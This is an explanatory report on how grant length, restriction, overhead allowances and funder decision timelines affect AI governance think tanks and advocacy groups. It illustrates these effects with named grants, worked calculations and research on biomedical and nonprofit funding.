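# Long-Term Core Funding and Project Grants for AI Governance Organisations: Evidence and Tradeoffs

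## What is the difference between core funding, project grants and multi-year grants?

AI governance organisations are think tanks, university centres, advocacy groups and training bodies that work on rules and institutions for artificial intelligence from outside both government and AI companies. Grants from foundations and wealthy donors pay for most of their work. These grants differ in how long they last and how freely the recipient may spend them, which affects what an organisation can plan, whom it can hire and which questions it can take on.

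Much of the work is policy research. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, studies AI standards, international agreements and the governance of the computing power that AI depends on, for example. Other groups advise the people who write the rules. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standard-setting, brings AI specialists into the committees that draft technical standards. Advocacy groups such as European Digital Rights monitor how governments enforce the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, and use complaints and lawsuits where they think enforcement falls short. Other organisations train people. Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals*, an earlier version of a call for AI governance work, gave as examples BlueDot Impact's course on AI governance and the fellowship of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places people with technical knowledge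 in American policy jobs.

Little of this brings in money. A think tank that hopes to change a law gives its report away, because a paywall would keep out some of the officials it wants to reach. The public benefits from a better law but can't be charged for it. AI companies have an interest in the work and could pay, but an organisation that depended on their fees would struggle to convince anyone that its advice on regulating them was impartial. Some funders also restrict whose money they accept. The Astralis Foundation, a British grantmaker, accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees, from governments, or from political parties active in AI policy, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest of funders.

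One group of funders, which includes Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, focuses mainly on catastrophic risks from advanced AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grants for the investor Jaan Tallinn and other donors. A second group focuses more on rights and the public interest. It consists of the Ford Foundation, the European AI & Society Fund, and Humanity AI, a joint effort by Ford, MacArthur, Packard and other foundations. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists Humanity AI's first awards. The two groups overlap somewhat, since Packard also funds meetings of scientists on catastrophic risk.

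### Length and restriction

The phrase "long-term core funding" joins two features that a funder can give or withhold separately.

Grants differ in what the money can be spent on and how long the funder commits to providing it. Core funding, which American funders call general operating support or general support, can be spent on anything within an organisation's mission. A project grant pays only for a named piece of work. Either kind is a multi-year grant if the funder commits at the outset to two years or more. An organisation that wins six one-year grants in a row has never held a multi-year grant, because it could never count on more than a year of funding at a time.

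MacArthur Foundation's *Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society* shows how much two grants from one funder can differ, even when both go to the same recipient, here a partnership of more than 100 companies, charities and universities. In 2019 MacArthur gave the Partnership $5,000 over one month for an event at a conference in Vancouver. In 2025 MacArthur gave it $750,000 over three years and two months for general operations.

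Those two grants sit at opposite corners. The other combinations are just as real:

- Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists a 2026 grant of core support for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, at which leading scientists from different countries work on reducing risks from AI. The term is 12 months.
- European AI & Society Fund's *15 new grantees to hold governments, employers and tech companies accountable* announces projects for the following year. One went to AI Forensics, a non-profit that audits the algorithms of large platforms, to use a European rule giving researchers access to platform data.
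- Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* (2025) records two years of general support. Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and makes many of the grants that Coefficient Giving recommends.
- Good Ventures' *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2025) records a grant of the same length, for a single research project on international AI governance led by Matt Sheehan.

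| | Core funding | Project grant |
|---|---|---|
| **About one year** | International Dialogues on AI Safety: $150,000 over 12 months, 2026 (Packard Foundation) | AI Forensics: €160,000 for about a year, 2025 (European AI & Society Fund) |
| **Two years or more** | Institute for AI Policy and Strategy: $11,510,081 over two years, 2025 (Good Ventures) | Carnegie Endowment: $443,732 over two years, 2025 (Good Ventures) |

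The Packard grant is flexible but lasts only a year, so core funding is not always long-term. Its flexibility is also limited, because the grant goes to the institute that hosts the Dialogues but the core support is for the Dialogues themselves. It therefore funds a programme rather than a whole organisation. A year earlier, the Packard Foundation gave twice as much for the same Dialogues, also for 12 months, without the word "core" in the stated purpose.

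A grant's size is separate from whether it is core or project funding and from how long it lasts. The two Good Ventures grants in the table date from the same month and run for the same length of time, but one is 26 times as large as the other. The larger grant supports a whole think tank, while the smaller one supports a single project inside a much bigger institution.

Some project grants are also less restrictive than others. Good Ventures lists $8,324,325 over three years to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for work on AI policy and governance. The centre may not spend that money on other subjects, such as naval strategy, but its researchers have far more freedom within AI policy than the Carnegie project allows. Other grants combine core and project funding. Ford Foundation's *AI Now Institute Inc* (2025) records $1,015,000 for the AI Now Institute, which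 studies concentrated power in the technology industry. The grant combines general support with project money for institutional strengthening, which means spending on the organisation's own management, finance systems, governance and staff development. It runs from September 2025 to August 2026, so this core funding also covers a single year.

A funder can give multi-year grants to every organisation in a round but limit unrestricted funding to some of them. The European AI & Society Fund's *€1.8 million to sustain 14 public interest organisations redirecting AI* explains that the fund renewed its support for all 14 organisations for two years, but only eight were eligible for unrestricted funding.

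The length of a grant means something slightly different for project and core funding. Under Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*, holders of restricted grants must return any money they have not spent by the end date or ask for an extension, but recipients of general support are exempt. The term of a project grant is therefore a deadline for spending, while the term of a core grant is closer to an estimate of how long the money should last, and a frugal organisation can carry some of it forward.

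### Indirect costs, reserves, runway and staged grants

Indirect costs, or overhead, are the costs that no single project causes, such as rent, accounting, management and fundraising. Project funders often cap them. Coefficient Giving allows universities no more than 10% of a project's direct costs, a limit it describes as non-negotiable, and typically allows other organisations 15%. So a think tank running a project with direct costs of $200,000 could usually add $30,000 for overhead. If the project's fair share of overhead is $50,000, the think tank has to find the other $20,000 elsewhere, most obviously from core funding. The Hewlett Foundation, by contrast, sets no fixed rate and commits to paying the true costs of the projects it supports.

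Reserves and runway are easy to confuse because both measure how long an organisation could last. Reserves are the unrestricted money it can spend at once. Evaluators measure them as liquid unrestricted net assets, which exclude things like buildings and equipment that an organisation cannot quickly turn into cash. Runway is the number of months it can keep operating on money it already holds or that funders have promised. For example, suppose a think tank spends $100,000 a month and has $1 million in the bank, $700,000 of it tied to named projects. Its reserves are the remaining $300,000, which would last three months. If a funder has promised another $500,000, its runway is 15 months, because held and promised money total $1.5 million. That figure holds only if the projects go ahead and the promised money arrives.

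A staged grant is one that the funder pays in parts, with the later parts depending on a review or on agreed conditions. A three-year grant of $900,000 might pay $300,000 at the start and the same again after each of two annual reviews. The recipient knows from the start how much more it can get and what it must do to get it, unlike the recipient of a one-year grant that the funder might later renew. Manifund reports that Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind, a 2026 call for founders of new AI safety organisations, sorts funding into pre-seed, seed and scale, terms taken from venture capital, with sums rising from $200,000 to more than $200 million. These levels are for organisations of different maturity, and a founder who wins pre-seed funding has no promise of seed funding.

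### The life of a grant

The Carnegie grant came through an open call for AI governance work, and the funder has published enough about the call to trace each step of the application process.

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* asked applicants to start with an expression of interest, which it suggested should take an hour at most. Applicants had to say whether they wanted funding for a research project, a training programme, general support or something else. The funder held requests for general support to a higher standard. It looked for a solid record in the same line of work, future plans close to past successes, and sound financial management, including an "appropriate runway". An organisation funded project by project may find the runway hardest to show. First-time recipients could typically expect one or two years of funding, with renewal if the work went well.

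Most applicants heard back within a week, and the funder aimed to answer all of them within three. Those who passed this stage wrote a full proposal, which the funder estimated would take two to six hours, and waited up to three more weeks. A member of the funder's staff then questioned the applicant about its plans, its budget and what it would do with a larger or smaller sum. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, this investigation takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time. Complex and multi-year grants usually take four to six months.

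Senior staff first give conditional approval, often within a week or two. The foundation or donor fund that will pay the grant then does its own legal checks before formally approving it. More than 99.5% of conditionally approved grants have been paid. In 2024, the median wait between approval and payment was 22 days for an American nonprofit, 40 for a nonprofit abroad and 76 for a university abroad.

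By these figures, an American nonprofit waits roughly 2.5 to 5.5 months from the first form to receiving the money, or roughly 5.5 to 8.5 months for a multi-year grant. These totals exclude the time spent writing the proposal.

Other funders award grants in scheduled rounds. The Survival and Flourishing Fund closed its main 2026 round on 22 April and published its recommendations on 30 September, more than five months later. Manifund notes that the chief executive of the company running the round acknowledged delays. On 3 October, the fund withdrew one of the recommendations. For applicants who cannot wait, the fund has a faster route called Speculation Grants. About 40 people each hold a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 and can approve grants from it between rounds. This is a form of regranting, in which a funder gives money to people or organisations that then choose the final recipients.

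A grant's start date determines which expenses it can cover. Under Coefficient Giving's rules, a grant normally starts when the last party signs, and it does not cover earlier expenses. By contrast, Ford approved its grant to AI Now in November 2025 with a start date two months earlier, in September.

Reporting can be lighter than new grantees expect. Coefficient Giving does not ask for formal written reports by default. An investigator contacts the grantee, commonly every six months, to hear about progress and problems by phone or through a short form. Written reports are mainly for cases where the law or a paying partner requires them, such as some grants abroad or work that involves lobbying. One such partner, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, asks some recipients for annual reports. Coefficient Giving's staff typically do not see these reports and advise recipients to spend as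 little time on them as possible.

Near the end of a grant, a recipient that is eligible for renewal goes through another investigation, which focuses on what it did with the last grant and is quicker than the first for some projects. A good record helps but doesn't guarantee renewal. The European AI & Society Fund considered renewal proposals from 24 existing recipients and turned down 10. Newcomers had a much lower success rate in the fund's accountability programme, which received 325 proposals for 15 grants, but the comparison is rough because the two programmes had different aims. If an organisation loses a large grant and finds no replacement of similar size, its income drops suddenly while its salaries and rent stay the same, which people in the field call a funding cliff.

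## How do short grant cycles affect staff, planning and research?

The approaching end of a grant can hurt an organisation even if the funder eventually renews it. For months beforehand, the organisation's leaders don't know whether the funder will renew, but they still have to decide whether to extend a contract, advertise a senior post or begin a two-year study. With short grants, they spend much of their time in this position.

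### How far ahead an organisation can promise

Suppose one funder pays for everything an organisation does, in grants of L months, and decides on each renewal m months before the current grant ends. The funder has always renewed so far, but future renewals aren't guaranteed. The organisation has m months of assured funding just before a decision and L + m months just after a renewal. That period then shrinks by one month every month until the next decision, so its average is the midpoint, m + L/2 months.

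If a funder renews each grant two months before it ends, an organisation on 12-month grants has between 2 and 14 months of assured funding at any time, with an average of 8. On 36-month grants, the range is 2 to 38 months and the average is 20.

The gap is wider for hiring. An organisation needs at least 12 months of assured funding to promise a new employee a full year's pay. On 12-month grants, it has that much for only two months after each decision, or 17% of the time, compared with 26 months out of 36, or 72%, on 36-month grants.

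| Grant length | Assured funding, lowest to highest | Average | Share of time it can promise one year's pay | Share of time it can promise two years' pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 to 14 months | 8 months | 17% | never |
| 24 months | 2 to 26 months | 14 months | 58% | 8% |
| 36 months | 2 to 38 months | 20 months | 72% | 39% |
| 60 months | 2 to 62 months | 32 months | 83% | 63% |

With six months of reserves, the organisation on 12-month grants could promise a year's pay 67% of the time instead of 17%. If the funder decided six months before the end of a 12-month grant, the share would rise from 17% to 50% even without reserves. However, the funder would then be judging only six months of work, which weakens the review that is one of the main reasons for keeping grants short. If the funder decides a month after a 12-month grant has run out, an organisation without reserves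 never has more than 11 months of assured money, so it can never promise a full year's pay.

The funder has approved every renewal so far. If each yearly renewal had an 85% chance of approval, an organisation would have about a 52% chance (0.85⁴) of getting the four renewals in a row it needs for five unbroken years of funding. With three-year grants and the same approval rate, it would need only one renewal, so its chance would be 85%. A funder may well be stricter about a three-year commitment, but its renewal rate would have to fall to 52% before the longer grants became as risky.

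The 52% figure assumes that every organisation has the same chance of renewal. If half were certain of renewal and the other half had a 70% chance each year, the average would still be 85% at the first renewal, but 62% would reach five years, because many of those with lower odds would drop out early. Renewal rates can also be well below 85%. In the European AI & Society Fund's renewal round, 14 of 24 recipients (58%) succeeded.

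Five years is not long for policy work. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose AI models began to apply in August 2025. An organisation that started work on the proposal with a one-year grant would have needed four renewals (the 52% case) to stay funded until then. Complaints and lawsuits over enforcement come after that.

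In the United States, a federal law is at a much earlier stage. Leicht's *The Flood* describes the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages that two members of the House of Representatives presented in mid-2026. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* explains that any such bill needs 60 of 100 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and 67 there plus 290 in the House to overcome a presidential veto. The newly elected Congress has two years, after which any unfinished bill must start again. A group with a one-year grant has to win a renewal halfway through that period.

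Some policy work can easily be finished within a one-year grant. A response to a government consultation, for example, may take a few weeks.

### Several funders with staggered end dates

An organisation can reduce these swings without persuading anyone to give longer grants. Suppose three funders each pay a third of its budget in 36-month grants that end a year apart, and each funder again decides on renewal two months before its grant ends. Just before a decision, the three grants have 2, 14 and 26 months left, which together cover 14 months of the full budget, compared with 2 months under a single funder. Just after a renewal, they cover 26 months, compared with 38. The average is 20 months in both cases, but the organisation is in far less danger at the low point when it has three funders.

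This organisation can always promise a year's pay to two thirds of its staff. If one funder leaves, the organisation loses a third of its income but has time to look for a replacement. Staggering helps even with 12-month grants. If the end dates are four months apart, the newest grant covers a full year ahead half of the time, so a director who is flexible about start dates can usually offer one person a year-long contract.

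With three funders, the organisation has to write three sets of applications and reports. The calculation assumes that the organisation may move money between posts, which restricted grants often forbid, and that the funders decide independently. If they rely on the same advisers, they may all stop funding it in the same year.

### Contracts, hiring and departures

A director with eight months of assured funding can either offer a new hire an eight-month contract or offer a longer one and risk redundancies if the grant isn't renewed. Senior candidates are the hardest to recruit on either basis, because they usually have a secure job to give up and may have to move a family. They also have the most offers from elsewhere, so they can leave first when renewal looks doubtful.

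No published survey of staff or leaders in AI safety or governance appears to have measured how often this happens. The best measurements come from American biomedical research, where the National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the largest federal funder. Its standard grant, the R01, lasts four to five years, and the lead scientist can then apply to renew it.

Tham (2023), in *Science, interrupted*, used payment records from 31 universities to study grants that the NIH renewed, but whose new funding began more than 30 days after the old grant ended. Laboratories with only one such grant cut their spending by 52% over 16 months, and by 96% in the worst month, compared with laboratories whose renewals came through on time. Most of the cut came from payments to staff. Spending took about nine months after the old grant expired to catch up.

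These laboratories all had their grants renewed, so delay alone caused the damage. More than 20% of successful renewals between 2005 and 2018 arrived over 30 days late.

In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) tracked laboratory staff through tax and census records. In laboratories with a single grant, a funding delay raised the probability that a staff member was no longer working in the United States by 3 percentage points, or about 40%. For graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, it rose by 6.1 points. About half of the people whom the delays pushed out of American jobs seem to have left the country. Those who stayed in American jobs earned 20% less than peers in laboratories without a gap, so most were not moving to better-paid work in industry.

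Delays of more than 90 days did no more harm than shorter ones, which suggests that universities could not cover even a brief gap. One scientist told Tham and colleagues about a technician who had already started another job by the time the money arrived. In laboratories with several R01s, the delays had no measurable effect on employment or pay, and Tham found that total spending also held steady. This is good evidence for staggered funding, though all the grants came from the same funder.

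The NIH did not assign delays at random, and it may have sped up renewals for stronger laboratories. This is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the two groups looked similar before the gap and the harm appeared only in laboratories without a second grant.

These findings may apply differently to a think tank. The delays did not affect the employment of faculty, which Tham and colleagues attribute to their long-term and university-supported contracts. An independent AI governance organisation has no university to support its staff, so its director may be as exposed as its research assistants. If its grants are short, it also faces renewal every year instead of every four or five years. Staff who leave may not lose pay, since AI companies and governments also want people who understand AI policy, but the organisation would still lose a trained colleague.

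### What people choose to work on

Renewal dates also affect which research an organisation chooses. As the previous section reported, Coefficient Giving takes one to three months to investigate an applicant. If a funder with the same timetable wants to decide by month 10 of a one-year grant, it must begin its review between months 7 and 9. A study of how companies respond to a new law, begun in month 1, will have produced few results by then, but a briefing paper will be finished. A sensible director who needs the renewal will commission the briefing paper. With a three-year grant, the same review begins between months 31 and 33, so the longer study is a reasonable choice.

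Even small studies can overrun a year. *Bursaries, writing grants and fellowships* describes an Australian scheme for primary health care research that had to make one-year awards because its government funder worked in annual cycles. Mentors supported about half of the bursary and writing-grant holders beyond that year. More than 80% finished within two years, but a few took as long as 29 months.

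The best-known evidence that longer, more forgiving funding changes research comes from *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011), which compared two ways of funding leading American life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private research funder, appointed scientists for five years at a time, let them change direction, and reviewed them leniently the first time. If it did not renew an appointment, it phased out the money over two years. National Institutes of Health (NIH) grants had defined aims, shorter review cycles and little tolerance of failure.

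Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who were also very good but depended on ordinary grants. They gave more weight to the prize winners whose background and earlier publications most resembled those of the HHMI scientists, and measured how each group's output changed after the appointments.

HHMI scientists published 39% more papers than the comparison would predict, and 96% more papers in the most-cited 1%. They also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their least-cited work from before their appointment. An increase in both highly cited and poorly cited papers is what one would expect if the scientists were taking bigger risks. It is harder to explain if HHMI merely picked rising stars, because they should not have started to produce more poorly cited papers.

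Selection could still explain part of the effect, because HHMI's judges may have seen promise that publication records don't show, and weighting cannot correct for that. The appointments also combined a longer term with more freedom, tolerance of failure, prestige and generous money, so the effect of length alone is unknown. Tham adds that a programme as expensive as HHMI's would be hard to extend to most scientists. For AI governance, the study supports giving strong people time and freedom together, but it does not show that extending a tightly specified project from one year to three would have a similar effect.

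Studies that compare project funding with block funding give less support to the case for secure funding. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) distinguishes competitive funding, which scientists typically seek through written proposals, from block funding, which goes directly to universities. Block funding is the closest equivalent to core funding in public science. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) summarises a 2018 comparison of the two in Japan by Wang and colleagues. Competitive projects produced more novel work on average, but the advantage was limited to high-status scientists. Among low-status scientists, competitive funding was associated with less novel work. *The Impact of Research Funding on Knowledge Creation and Dissemination* (2020) reports the same average advantage for competitive funding.

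One possible reason is that reviewers let famous applicants take risks and expect everyone else to play safe. *The geography of novel and atypical research* reviews other research consistent with this, in which novel proposals tend to get lower ratings. If the pattern holds in AI governance, frequent competition would most harm young, little-known organisations, and a famous institute might do its boldest work under project grants.

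It is reasonable to infer from this evidence that short grant cycles push people towards safe, quick work, but nobody has measured the effect of grant length alone. *Is Research Funding Always Beneficial?* (2022) points out that grants also differ in how hard they are to win, whether they fund a person or a project, and whether anyone evaluates the results. It concludes that no comprehensive study can separate these types of grant in practice.

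### The time that applications cost

The time researchers spend applying for grants is better documented. *To Apply or Not to Apply* (von Hippel and von Hippel, 2015) surveyed 195 astronomers and psychologists who sought American federal grants. An average proposal took the lead scientist 116 hours and colleagues 55 hours. Spending more hours on a proposal did not improve its chances, but people who submitted more proposals won more money, which rewards researchers for applying constantly.

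Other surveys found that applications took a similar amount of time or longer. In *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review*, the median applicant spent 15 days on an application, and the median lead applicant spent 25. People with eight or more submissions in three years took 13 days, while those with three or fewer took 21. Successful applicants in this survey spent more time than unsuccessful ones, contrary to what von Hippel and von Hippel found. *Can't We Do Better?* cites a survey of applicants to Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council, who spent 38 days on a new proposal and 28 on resubmitting an old one.

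AI governance funders generally ask for much less of applicants' time. Coefficient Giving's estimates for the expression of interest, the full proposal and the investigation add up to 23 to 27 hours, about a seventh of the 171 hours in the American survey. The first form in Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a call for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer, should take under an hour. These are the funders' estimates, and applicants may well take longer.

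The burden in this field therefore depends more on how often an organisation must apply, and how often it fails, than on any one form. If each application takes 25 hours, an organisation with four funders would spend 100 hours a year applying for one-year grants, but only about 33 if the grants lasted three years. Unsuccessful applications can take far more time than that. The European AI & Society Fund's accountability programme received 325 proposals for 15 grants. If each proposal took only ten hours, applicants spent more than 200 hours for every grant awarded. In a small organisation, those hours come mostly from the director and senior researchers, who are also the people officials want to meet.

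Shorter application forms also have drawbacks for funders. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, a recommender in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round complained that the fund's application was exceptionally long and put off some promising projects. The recommender also said that reviewers relied on AI summaries because they could not read everything. Ethan Ashkie, who runs the company that organises the round, replied that a shorter form would bring in more low-effort proposals. The number of proposals had already risen from about 120 in 2025 to about 200. A commenter who was used to NIH applications of more than 100 pages thought the fund's form was easy by comparison.

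An Australian health research centre tried short proposals and faster peer review in four funding rounds in 2012 and 2013. According to *Streamlined research funding using short proposals and accelerated peer review*, applicants spent a median of four or five days on a proposal and had a decision in six to eight weeks. The grants were small, with median budgets of AU$60,000 to AU$75,000, and a funder would reasonably want more information before funding a whole institute.

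### Late decisions in 2026

Several AI funders were slow in 2026, and some missed their own deadlines. Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, closed calls on trustworthy AI and on interpretability in May and promised decisions in the summer. By 1 November, Manifund had found no announcement of winners for either call. It also found none for a third call, on interactions between AI systems, which closed in August with decisions due in the autumn. Schmidt Sciences may have told applicants privately, so they may have waited less time than the public record suggests. These calls were for technical research, but AI governance groups apply to several of the other funders with delays.

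The Survival and Flourishing Fund, by contrast, had said from the start that it would publish its main recommendations in September, and it did so on the last day of the month. Most of the five-month wait was therefore planned. In an update three weeks before publication, Ashkie acknowledged the delays already mentioned, and also that the process had caused confusion and that some applications recommended by the fund's evaluators never went forward. Within two weeks of publication, the fund had revised the total down by about $1.4 million.

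With a wait this long, an organisation whose previous grant ended on 31 August could have applied by the April deadline, more than four months ahead, and still not have heard until a month after its money ran out. *SFF is very suboptimal*, a post by one of the round's recommenders, argued that many projects need at least a year's runway before they can start or grow, and that facts and plans change in five months. It also said that almost no applicant could predict how much it would receive. This is one participant's opinion, although another recommender from the round endorsed it in the comments.

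The fund's faster Speculation Grants helped. Ashkie reported that speculators had approved over $8 million in April and May, while the fund later recommended $63.13 million in its main round.

Lightcone Commons, a new rival platform on which several donors share evaluators, was meant to be quicker. Zvi (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, reported that it would close its first round on 23 August and make recommendations by about 23 October. According to Manifund, it had published no results by 1 November, but one recipient had announced its grant, so the platform had probably told applicants by then. The Transformative AI Fund, which gives early-stage grants for AI safety and governance, promises an answer in six to eight weeks, but it warned applicants on its form to expect longer.

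Funders sometimes have good reasons to wait, such as an uncertain budget or the chance that better proposals will arrive. Tham argues that a funder should weigh the benefit of waiting against the harm of disrupting work that it will end up funding anyway, especially if it cannot judge quality very precisely. A funder that cannot decide in time could at least pay existing grantees' salaries for a few extra months.

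Some funders decide much faster, mostly on small sums. BlueDot Impact, which began making grants on a large scale in 2026, takes five days on average to decide on grants of up to $20,000, and about four weeks for grants of up to $200,000 to new projects and organisations. A think tank that spends $100,000 a month would use up $200,000 in two months. Some funders that offer more have also set themselves short deadlines. The GTR AI Safety Fund, a German programme that opened in September 2026 and can support organisations for several years, aims to give a first response within 21 days. The Astralis Foundation expects to make final decisions within eight weeks in its call, where most grants will be between $100,000 and $2 million. Applications closed on 23 October, so those who applied at the deadline should hear by about 18 December.

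## What changes when a grant is restricted to a project?

Longer grants reduce problems with renewal and hiring, but a three-year project grant can still leave an organisation weaker than the same amount of core funding over three years. The project grant may not cover the rent, and the organisation can't save what is left over. If policy changes, the staff on the grant still have to finish the project.

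### Unpaid overhead

An organisation that spends $2.0 million a year directly on projects and $600,000 on indirect costs has an overhead rate of 30%. If its project grants pay all the direct costs plus 10% for overhead, it recovers $200,000 of its indirect costs and must find the other $400,000 elsewhere. Winning more projects on the same terms would increase the shortfall if indirect costs grew in proportion, so doubling both would raise it to $800,000.

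Some funders allow more for indirect costs. Coefficient Giving usually allows 15%. The Ford Foundation raised its minimum from 20% to 25% in January 2023, according to Funding for Real Change's *Synthesis report*. In *Changing How We Support Indirect Costs*, the MacArthur Foundation announced a rate of 29% on all new project grants from January 2020.

| Overhead allowance | Recovered | Still to find |
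|---|---|---|
| 10% | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| 15% (Coefficient Giving's usual limit) | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| 25% (Ford's minimum) | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| 29% (MacArthur's rate) | $580,000 | $20,000 |

Core funders usually cover the shortfall. If a foundation gives this organisation $500,000 of general support and the project funders pay 10%, $400,000 of the gift goes on overhead for those funders' projects, leaving $100,000 for anything new. *Pay-What-It-Takes Philanthropy* (Eckhart Queenan, Etzel and Prasad, 2016) reports that Save the Children USA spent $12 million to $18 million of its unrestricted money this way in 2014.

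Project funders have two reasonable replies. The first is that one extra project adds little to the rent, so 10% may cover the overhead it causes. That can be true of one small grant to a large institute, but if every funder reasons this way, the rent isn't covered. The second is that paying a higher overhead rate from the same budget leaves less for projects. Grantmakers for Effective Organizations' *5 tips for grantee-centered, values-aligned indirect cost policy* points out that a $100,000 grant with $20,000 for overhead leaves $80,000 for the project, and the funder can't expect the same results as from $90,000. In the example above, if funders kept their total at $2.2 million but paid the full 30%, the organisation could afford about $1.7 million of project work instead of $2.0 million.

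### What overhead really costs

The best-known measurements of indirect costs come from Bridgespan, a consultancy for nonprofits and their funders. For a 2016 article, Eckhart Queenan and colleagues examined the financial records of 20 well-known nonprofits. Even without counting fundraising, indirect costs ranged from 21% to 89% of direct costs, with a median of 40%. The median was 25% for organisations that deliver services directly and 63% for research laboratories.

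The 89% rate is a poor guide to AI governance because it comes from a nonprofit biomedical laboratory, which spent most of its overhead on buildings and specialised equipment that a think tank doesn't need. Funding for Real Change describes later research, from 2018, that found lower overhead rates among the grantees of five large foundations, ranging from 12% to 60% with a median of 31%. The foundations had underpaid by an average of 17 percentage points, which would be $340,000 a year on $2.0 million of direct costs.

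Other evidence also points to about 30%. MacArthur Foundation's *Linking Indirect Costs* found that 70% of the foundation's grantees had reported indirect cost rates above its old cap of 15%. Bridgespan's *Accelerating the Movement Toward Funding Practices That Strengthen Nonprofits* cites an analysis of tax filings from more than 130,000 nonprofits, in which financially healthy organisations had rates of about 30% or more.

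These studies leave considerable doubt. Bridgespan's 20 nonprofits were well known and high-performing, with budgets of up to $650 million, so they don't represent small policy groups. Tax filings cover far more organisations but are less reliable. When Eckhart Queenan and colleagues compared eight nonprofits' filings with their own estimates of indirect costs, the two often differed. Accountants also classify costs differently, and Funders for Real Cost, Real Change's *Indirect Cost Rate Guide* warns that rates may not be strictly comparable between organisations. Studies of what nonprofits spend on overhead also don't show how much they needed to spend.

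AI governance groups seldom publish comparable figures. The AI Policy Institute, a public charity that polls Americans about AI and briefs Congress, gave a rough breakdown of its $3.87 million budget for 2026. About 20% was for legal and compliance work, office space, travel and operations, equal to 25% of the rest of the budget. The true overhead rate could be higher, because operations staff salaries appear under another heading, or lower, because some of the travel probably belongs to particular projects.

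### The starvation cycle

Funders go on paying 10% or 15% for overhead even though it costs more. Gregory and Howard (2009), in *The Nonprofit Starvation Cycle*, argue that low allowances sustain themselves. Funders begin with unrealistic expectations about the cost of running a nonprofit. Nonprofits feel pressure to meet these expectations, so they spend too little on overhead and report even less than they spend. The reports lead funders to think low overhead is normal and to expect still more work for the same money.

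Gregory and Howard studied four national youth organisations, which reported overhead of 13% to 22% but actually spent 17% to 35%. They also drew on the Nonprofit Overhead Cost Study, a five-year project that examined more than 220,000 tax filings. Over a third of the organisations in those filings reported no fundraising costs, and one in eight reported no management costs. As an example of the damage from underspending on overhead, Gregory and Howard describe a network of youth programmes whose staff spent a quarter of their time collecting data by hand because the network had never paid for a proper system.

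This is good evidence that nonprofits under-report overhead, but weaker evidence for a cycle. To establish a cycle, one would have to show that low reports in one year lead funders to expect less overhead later. The pressure was also less widespread than Gregory and Howard suggest. In the Overhead Cost Study's survey, 36% of nonprofits felt pressure from government agencies, 30% from donors and 24% from foundations. Gregory and Howard worked for Bridgespan, which sells advice on the kind of management capacity they want nonprofits to build. Some suspicion of overhead is also healthy, since a very high figure can be a sign that a charity exists mainly to pay its managers and fundraisers.

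The argument about misreporting may apply less to AI governance, because most groups raise their money from a few professional funders who can ask for the real figures, rather than from a public that compares charities by their overhead ratios. But reporting costs honestly doesn't help much if the funder doesn't raise its cap. Some funders work around their own caps. Eckhart Queenan and colleagues examined ten grantees of one major foundation and found that seven received extra money through work-arounds, such as separate general support or treating indirect costs as direct ones. These deals take time to negotiate, and they favour organisations that already know the funder well.

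### No way to save

Even a project grant that paid the full 30% would not help an organisation build reserves, because unspent money normally goes back to the funder while the organisation pays for any overrun. Reserves therefore have to come from unrestricted income.

Suppose the organisation in the example raises $500,000 of unrestricted money a year and wants three months of reserves, or $650,000. With a 10% allowance, it can save $100,000 of that money a year, so reaching the target takes six and a half years. If its project grants covered their full costs, it could save all $500,000 and reach the target in about 16 months.

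In *Momentum for Change*, Eckhart Queenan, Etzel and colleagues (2019) studied 274 nonprofits that were among the most popular with the 15 largest American foundations. Forty per cent had less than three months of reserves, and 30 had negative reserves. More than half had run deficits in at least two of the previous five years. They attribute this mainly to project grants, which make up more than three quarters of American foundation giving. That is plausible, but the study has no comparison group of similar nonprofits on core funding, so the figures can't show how much of the weakness comes from restriction rather than poor management or bad luck.

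### Staff and research agendas

Restriction also limits what an organisation can do when policy changes. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers fill American orders before selling to "countries of concern". *Stop donating to AI safety research*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the Senate passed the bill in October 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, but negotiators dropped it after Nvidia lobbied against it. A think tank that wanted to publish analysis before the negotiations ended had only weeks. If a grant for a two-year study of data-centre security paid its chip specialist's salary, the director would have had to ask the funder's permission to reassign that person, and the negotiations might have ended before the funder replied.

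Restrictions matter more when restricted grants pay for more of the staff's time. If project grants cover 90% of ten researchers' time, the director can move the equivalent of one person to urgent work, compared with five if the grants cover half. The terms of the grant also matter, since a grant for AI policy in general, like the one to the Center for a New American Security, would allow a switch from data centres to chip exports.

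Over several years, the same limits affect which questions an organisation studies. A funder who issues a call for projects has already decided which questions are worth asking. An organisation without core funding can study something else only if it finds another funder interested in it, so problems that no funder has noticed are especially hard to study. *Longitudinal evaluation of BUILD* (Dwyer-Voss, Bisiaux and colleagues, 2025), which examines Ford's programme of long, flexible grants, draws on recipients' accounts to define financial resilience partly as the freedom to follow one's own strategy instead of funders' priorities.

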